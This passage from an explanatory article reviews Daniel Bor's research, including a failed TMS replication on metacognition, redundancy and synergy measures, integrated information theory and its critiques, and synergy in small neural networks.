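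Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce this result in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex...*. A square and a diamond appeared on opposite sides of a screen for 33 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that made them harder to see. Participants said which shape was on which side, and whether they were guessing or had at least some confidence. The program kept adjusting the contrast so that participants were right about 75% of the time. They did 300 trials before stimulation and 300 after.

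The first experiment had 90 volunteers in five groups. One group received stimulation to the prefrontal cortex on both sides, one to the parietal cortex on both sides, one to both regions on the left, and one to both regions on the right. The control group received stimulation at the top of the head. Rounis's team had instead used a sham treatment, which participants could probably tell from the real thing because prefrontal TMS often makes the face twitch.

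After exclusions, 53 people remained, and stimulation had no detectable effect on metacognition in any group. On the main measure, the prefrontal group's score rose by 0.06 relative to the controls, whereas it fell by 0.4 in the 2010 study.

The second experiment tested whether any individuals showed the effect. All 27 volunteers had prefrontal stimulation, and anyone whose score changed by more than 0.4 in either direction came back for control stimulation on another day. Of the 17 people with usable data, three got worse by that much and four got better. Six of those seven also changed substantially after the control stimulation, and the seventh had improved after the prefrontal stimulation, so nobody got worse after prefrontal stimulation and stayed the same after the control, as expected if the effect were real. These seven people's scores evidently varied a good deal whatever the researchers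 stimulated, which would make a small effect hard to find.

### The dispute over excluded participants

Bor's team had excluded 27 of the 90 people in the first experiment because the main measure becomes unreliable when someone gives almost the same confidence rating every time. A tiny change in that person's answers can then produce a large change in their score. The same rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the 2010 study.

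When the researchers put those people back in, they did find a significant difference between the prefrontal and control groups. They included this analysis to show how unreliable scores could produce a false result, but Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters took it as a successful replication in their 2018 critique. According to *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the critics used computer simulations to argue that the exclusions did not reduce false positives and only made a true effect harder to detect. They also objected to changes in the design, and calculated that Bor's data supported the 2010 finding if one started by assuming it was as likely to be true as false.

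Bor and colleagues replied that a score that no longer measures metacognition should be excluded from the analysis, whatever simulations imply about error rates. The significant result also disappeared with a statistical test better suited to the data, and with two other ways of calculating the same measure. A 2016 study by Rahnev and colleagues had found that prefrontal stimulation improved metacognition, so the starting odds of an impairment were less than even.

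The reply is convincing on the replication claim, but it attributes the difference to an unexpected improvement in the control group and plays down the decline in the prefrontal group. The 2017 paper gives a fall of 0.29 in the prefrontal group and a rise of 0.45 in the controls. Excluding people could hide a true effect if stimulation had pushed those it affected most past the cut-off. There is no sign of this, since the rule removed similar proportions of both groups, four of the 17 people in the prefrontal group and five of the 18 controls.

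The more serious problem is that both studies were small. In Ruby's simulations, the chance of detecting a true effect was 41% in Bor's first experiment after exclusions, and about 31% in his second experiment and in the 2010 study. The combined data from Bor's two experiments were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect reported in 2010. This is reasonable evidence against an effect of that size, but a smaller one could still exist.

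The result also does not show that the network is unnecessary for awareness. The pulses may have been too weak or slightly misplaced, or other regions may have compensated. The experiments did not include a task known to depend on the prefrontal cortex, such as a working memory test, which could have shown whether the stimulation was working. Even if stimulation had impaired metacognition, making people worse at judging their answers, they might still have seen the shapes just as clearly. The null result weakens one of the few pieces of causal evidence for the network's role, leaving the theory more dependent on brain scans.

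Later work has not resolved the question. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (2020) used brain scans to aim the pulses and, as its title indicates, did find a prefrontal contribution when people judged faces. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still described the evidence from brain stimulation as inconsistent when they planned two more experiments. Bor's team had called for a larger study with scan-guided stimulation, a finer confidence scale and several kinds of control.

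## Measuring information in the brain, and the question of machines

Brain scans and magnetic pulses can suggest that a region matters for awareness, but they reveal little about how it works with other regions. Since 2020, much of Bor's research has addressed this problem by measuring the information that parts of the brain carry separately and together.

### Redundancy and synergy

The unit of information is the bit, the amount needed to specify the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result on two cards. Either card provides the full bit, so reading the second adds nothing. This redundancy is inefficient, but it preserves the result if one card is lost.

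Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light comes on only if their results differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Someone who sees one coin still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether the light is on, but someone who sees both knows for certain. Together the coins carry one bit of information about the light, though neither carries any alone. Information that parts of a system carry only in combination is called synergy.

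*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) uses eyesight to illustrate the difference between redundant, unique and synergistic information. What both eyes can see is redundant, so a person still sees it with one eye closed. What only one eye can see is unique to that eye. Depth perception from comparing the two images is synergistic because it needs both eyes.

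Williams and Beer turned these ideas into a formula in 2010. Whatever two sources reveal about a target divides into four amounts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first source + unique to the second source + synergistic

Each source alone provides the redundant amount plus its own unique amount. This gives three equations for four unknowns. In the coin examples there is only one sensible solution, but often there are several. If the target is a record of two separate coin tosses, each coin provides one bit and the pair provides two. The equations fit if each coin has one unique bit, but they fit equally well if there is one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

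To get an answer, researchers have to add a rule for measuring redundancy. A common one takes the smaller of the amounts the two sources provide alone. In this case it gives one redundant bit, even though the two coins are independent. Other rules avoid this but have their own drawbacks, and some of the properties researchers want from a rule are incompatible. Any figure for synergy in the brain therefore depends partly on the rule chosen.

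### Following information over time

The 2010 formula has a single target, but in a brain many regions change at once and affect one another. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) extended the formula to such systems. The paper's list of contributions credits Bor with helping to write it, but not with designing the research or analysing the data.

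The method compares two parts of a system at one moment and the next. At each moment, information can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second part, or synergistic, which makes 16 combinations across the two moments. For example, information that starts in one part and ends up in both has been copied, while information that is synergistic at both moments persists only in the combination of the parts.

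The method helps to explain a problem with Φ (phi), the quantity by which integrated information theory (IIT) measures integrated information. There are several versions of Φ, and a simple one subtracts the parts from the whole:

Φ = information the whole system carries about its own future − the sum of what each part carries about its own future

The first three systems below are Mediano and colleagues' examples, and the fourth shows how Φ can become negative. Each system has two parts, each either 0 or 1. The amounts are in bits.

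| What happens at each step | Whole | Sum of parts | Φ | Revised Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 takes part 1's old value, and part 1 becomes random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 1 becomes the XOR of both old values, and part 2 becomes random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts change at random, but their XOR stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts have the same random starting value and keep it | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

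The first three systems have the same Φ but work differently. One moves information between parts, another turns synergistic information into unique information, and the third keeps it synergistic throughout. In the fourth, both parts carry the same bit, so adding up their information counts that bit twice and makes Φ negative, which is hard to interpret. The revised Φ adds the redundant bit back and gives zero, which is more sensible for two parts that have no influence on each other.

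The choice of measure also matters in more realistic systems. Mediano and colleagues simulated a whole brain and gradually strengthened the connections between its regions. Around the strength at which the model best matched scans of awake people, the simple Φ fell well below zero while the revised Φ peaked. A researcher using the simple version might have concluded that the waking brain is especially poorly integrated.

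The team repeated its analyses with a second rule for redundancy. Across 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, the two versions of revised Φ had a correlation of 0.95. This is reassuring, though other rules might agree less well. The underlying theory is also still changing. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026) starts from a definition of synergy instead of redundancy. Galeano Munoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) also point out in *DIPHINE* that existing methods work only for data that are discrete or follow a bell curve. Brain recordings do not always fit either description.

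### A synergistic workspace

Luppi's team, which included Bor and Owen, used the method to look for something like the workspace in global workspace theory. They took fMRI scans of 100 resting volunteers, divided each brain into 454 regions, and calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair. In earlier work, they had found that synergy was especially common in prefrontal and parietal regions involved in complex thinking.

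The researchers sorted these synergy-rich regions into two groups. "Gateways" had synergistic links with many different brain networks, and "broadcasters" had redundant links with many. In this account, gateways combine information from different sources, and broadcasters send copies of the result around the brain. Most gateways were in the default mode network, which is involved in memory and thinking about oneself. Most broadcasters were in the executive control network, particularly the lateral prefrontal cortex. The names are partly interpretation, because the measures don't capture direction and so cannot show whether information is entering or leaving the workspace.

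The team then examined 15 volunteers (16 according to the paper's methods section) before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, along with 22 patients who had long-term disorders of consciousness after brain injury. They calculated the revised Φ between pairs of brain regions. Some links were weaker both in the patients and under anaesthesia, and recovered when the volunteers woke up. These links connected regions of the default mode network, including parts at the front and back of the brain. All of these regions were gateways.

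The simple Φ showed no such shared reductions. Luppi and colleagues take this as evidence that the revised version is better. It is somewhat circular to prefer a measure because it gives the result IIT predicts and then use that result to support the link with consciousness. But the revised version had a mathematical argument in its favour before anyone applied it to these patients.

It is less certain that everyone in the comparison was unconscious. Some patients were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed limited signs of awareness. The volunteers had stopped responding to speech, but people report dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia. The study may therefore partly be measuring a loss of responsiveness rather than a loss of consciousness.

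The results also fit poorly with the idea that the lateral prefrontal cortex, which featured heavily in Bor's chunking experiments, is central to consciousness. Integrated information there rose overall when people lost consciousness, though not consistently across analyses. But the volunteers were resting in the scanner, and the default mode network is more active at rest, while the executive network is more active during tasks. The prefrontal cortex might have played a larger role if they had been doing something difficult.

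### Complexity and cognitive reserve

Bor's Wellcome project on cognitive reserve used a simpler measure of information. In *Informational complexity as a neural marker of cognitive reserve*, Stolp, Mandke and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 38 people aged 60 to 84 as they did a boring task while alert and while drowsy. They treated continuing to perform well when drowsy as a sign of cognitive reserve.

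Participants lay back in a dark room with blankets and pillows and listened to 700 spoken digits, pressing a button after every digit except 3. A computer program used the four seconds of EEG before each digit to classify the participant as alert or drowsy. The researchers measured the complexity of the signal with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which counts distinct patterns. A repetitive signal contains few of them and is easy to compress, so it gets a low score.

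The team used each of four performance measures to split participants into those who coped better with drowsiness and those who coped worse. Complexity changed differently in the two groups when the split used average reaction time (p = 0.020) or missed responses (p = 0.003). The change did not differ significantly when the split used wrong button presses after a 3 or variation in reaction time. For average reaction time and missed responses, complexity rose in the people who coped better. According to the abstract, it fell in the others, but the results section shows no significant change in them.

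Age, education and IQ did not explain the findings, and a 2021 study of healthy young adults under mild sedation had found a similar pattern. Stolp and colleagues suggest that higher complexity reflects the brain compensating for drowsiness. However, they ran four tests on a fairly small group, and only the result for missed responses would survive a standard correction for multiple tests. The program also identified alertness partly by alpha waves, whose regular rhythm is easy to compress, so some of the rise in complexity might come from the loss of alpha waves rather than compensation.

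Calling complexity a marker of cognitive reserve is premature, because none of the participants had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The next step is to test whether complexity predicts which people with early Alzheimer's stay mentally able for longer.

### Strong and weak integrated information theory

These studies use ideas from IIT but do not depend on its main claim. IIT starts from six properties that every experience is assumed to have, such as unity and specificity, and derives the requirements a physical system must meet to have them. Its current version is far more complicated than subtracting parts from a whole. It uses one quantity to identify which pieces of matter are conscious, a "cause-effect structure" to describe what their experience is like, and Φ to measure how much consciousness there is.

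In 2022 Mediano, Rosas, Bor, Seth and Barrett proposed a distinction between strong and weak IIT, which Barrett and colleagues restate in their 2026 paper. Strong IIT is the claim that, in any physical system, an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. Weak IIT is the search for measures of information that help explain and predict particular features of consciousness, without the claim that these measures are identical to consciousness.

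The best evidence inspired by IIT supports the weak version. Researchers stimulate the brain with a pulse of TMS and record the response with EEG. In conscious people the response is varied and spreads widely, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more uniform and stays near the site of the pulse. The perturbational complexity index, a score based on this response, helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries. Strong IIT is compatible with these results, but so is global workspace theory. Still, probably no one would have invented the index without some version of IIT.

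Bor has co-written papers that treat the theory quite differently. *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) sets aside its claims about consciousness and applies the revised Φ to eight groups of 32 simulated oscillators, which are units that repeat a cycle. Φ peaked when the groups kept drifting in and out of synchrony and was zero when they were completely out of step. That a simple simulation can score highly is a good reason not to treat the revised Φ as a measure of consciousness. But *What it is like to be a bit*, from the same year, starts from the premise that measuring consciousness by integrated information has merit. Neither paper is a reliable guide to Bor's personal view.

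### Can anyone measure Φ in a brain?

In a 2026 paper sympathetic to integrated information theory, Barrett, Bor and five others find that the theory's central quantity, Φ, has no definite value for real physical systems. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state. This works for a system without memory. But if a brain's state is defined by which neurons are firing now, what happens next may also depend on what the neurons were doing a moment earlier.

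Choosing a better description of the system does not avoid this problem, because IIT requires comparing every possible way of dividing the system into components, states and time steps. Some of these will involve memory, and for those the formula has no unique answer. Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021 that including whole future histories might solve the problem, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it does not. IIT also has difficulty with continuous quantities such as voltage, because it treats all states as equally likely in advance, which makes no sense for a quantity with no fixed limits.

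So far, researchers have calculated Φ only for toy systems made of a few on-off units. Tononi and colleagues have described measures used on brain data as approximations to Φ, but Barrett's team considers them proxies. With an approximation, it is possible to work out how large the error might be, as physicists can when they use Newton's theory of gravity instead of Einstein's to calculate a rocket's path. A proxy is related to the quantity of interest, but no formula connects the two, as with gross domestic product and a country's standard of living. The perturbational complexity index and the revised Φ in the workspace study are both proxies in this sense. Different proxies can move in opposite directions when a system changes.

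This seems right, and it is a serious problem for strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with a structure that its mathematics cannot specify for a brain. It matters much less for weak IIT, because a proxy can be useful in a hospital without being close to Φ. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the theory around a system's current state, or around the continuous fields of physics, but take no position on whether this can work.

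Barrett and colleagues are more willing to defend IIT's panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. They interpret the theory as implying that space is filled with separate conscious patches, with no gaps between them, and that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one patch at a time. Nearly all of these patches have only a trace of experience. A group of critics publishing as IIT-Concerned in 2025 objected to this part of the theory. Barrett and colleagues reply that rival views are implausible too, since nobody has explained how entirely unconscious matter could produce experience. They also suggest calling minimal consciousness "proto-consciousness", which might ease worries about giving moral rights to things that do not deserve them.

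The reply shows that panpsychism alone is not enough reason to reject IIT, but it does little to make panpsychism more likely. Using a new name also does not change what the theory implies about consciousness in a stone.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a sharper objection in 2014. He argued that a large enough grid of logic gates, the simple switches in computers, would have a higher Φ than any given system, even while inactive. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid's experience would be minimal, like an empty space in which nothing ever changes. This makes the result less absurd, but it requires giving up the current theory's claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. They do recommend replacing Φ with several measures.

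Strong IIT makes some unusual predictions that researchers can test without calculating Φ. One is that experience can change when neurons that were already silent become unable to fire. The INTREPID consortium is trying to test this, but a clean comparison is difficult because even quiet neurons usually have some background activity.

### Artificial networks and conscious machines

Bor has also worked on synergy in artificial neural networks. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022; published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2024) studied small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some learned to copy one of two inputs, and others learned XOR, which requires both.

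After training, the researchers removed neurons one by one. Losing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than losing the least synergistic ones, especially in networks that had learned XOR. The researchers had trained other networks with dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. This made the networks more redundant and more resistant to damage. Networks trained this way to copy could lose over half their neurons before performance suffered, but XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

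Synergy also increased as networks learned several different tasks. Proca and colleagues conclude that redundancy makes learning robust, while synergy helps a network combine information and learn flexibly. The brain studies link synergy to consciousness in people, but these findings are about learning and do not imply that a network of 20 neurons is conscious when it learns XOR.

Bor's academic work contains little about whether a machine could be conscious. None of the titles on Queen Mary University of London's list of his publications is about machine consciousness. The 2026 paper discusses logic gates, but as a problem for IIT. Strong IIT ties consciousness to physical structure, not computation, so running the right program would not make a computer conscious if its hardware had the wrong structure. But Bor's name on a paper that assesses the theory does not mean that he accepts this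 conclusion.

Bor's chunking theory does not settle whether machines could be conscious either. Plenty of software finds patterns, and even if consciousness evolved to do that in animals, a machine might do it without being conscious.
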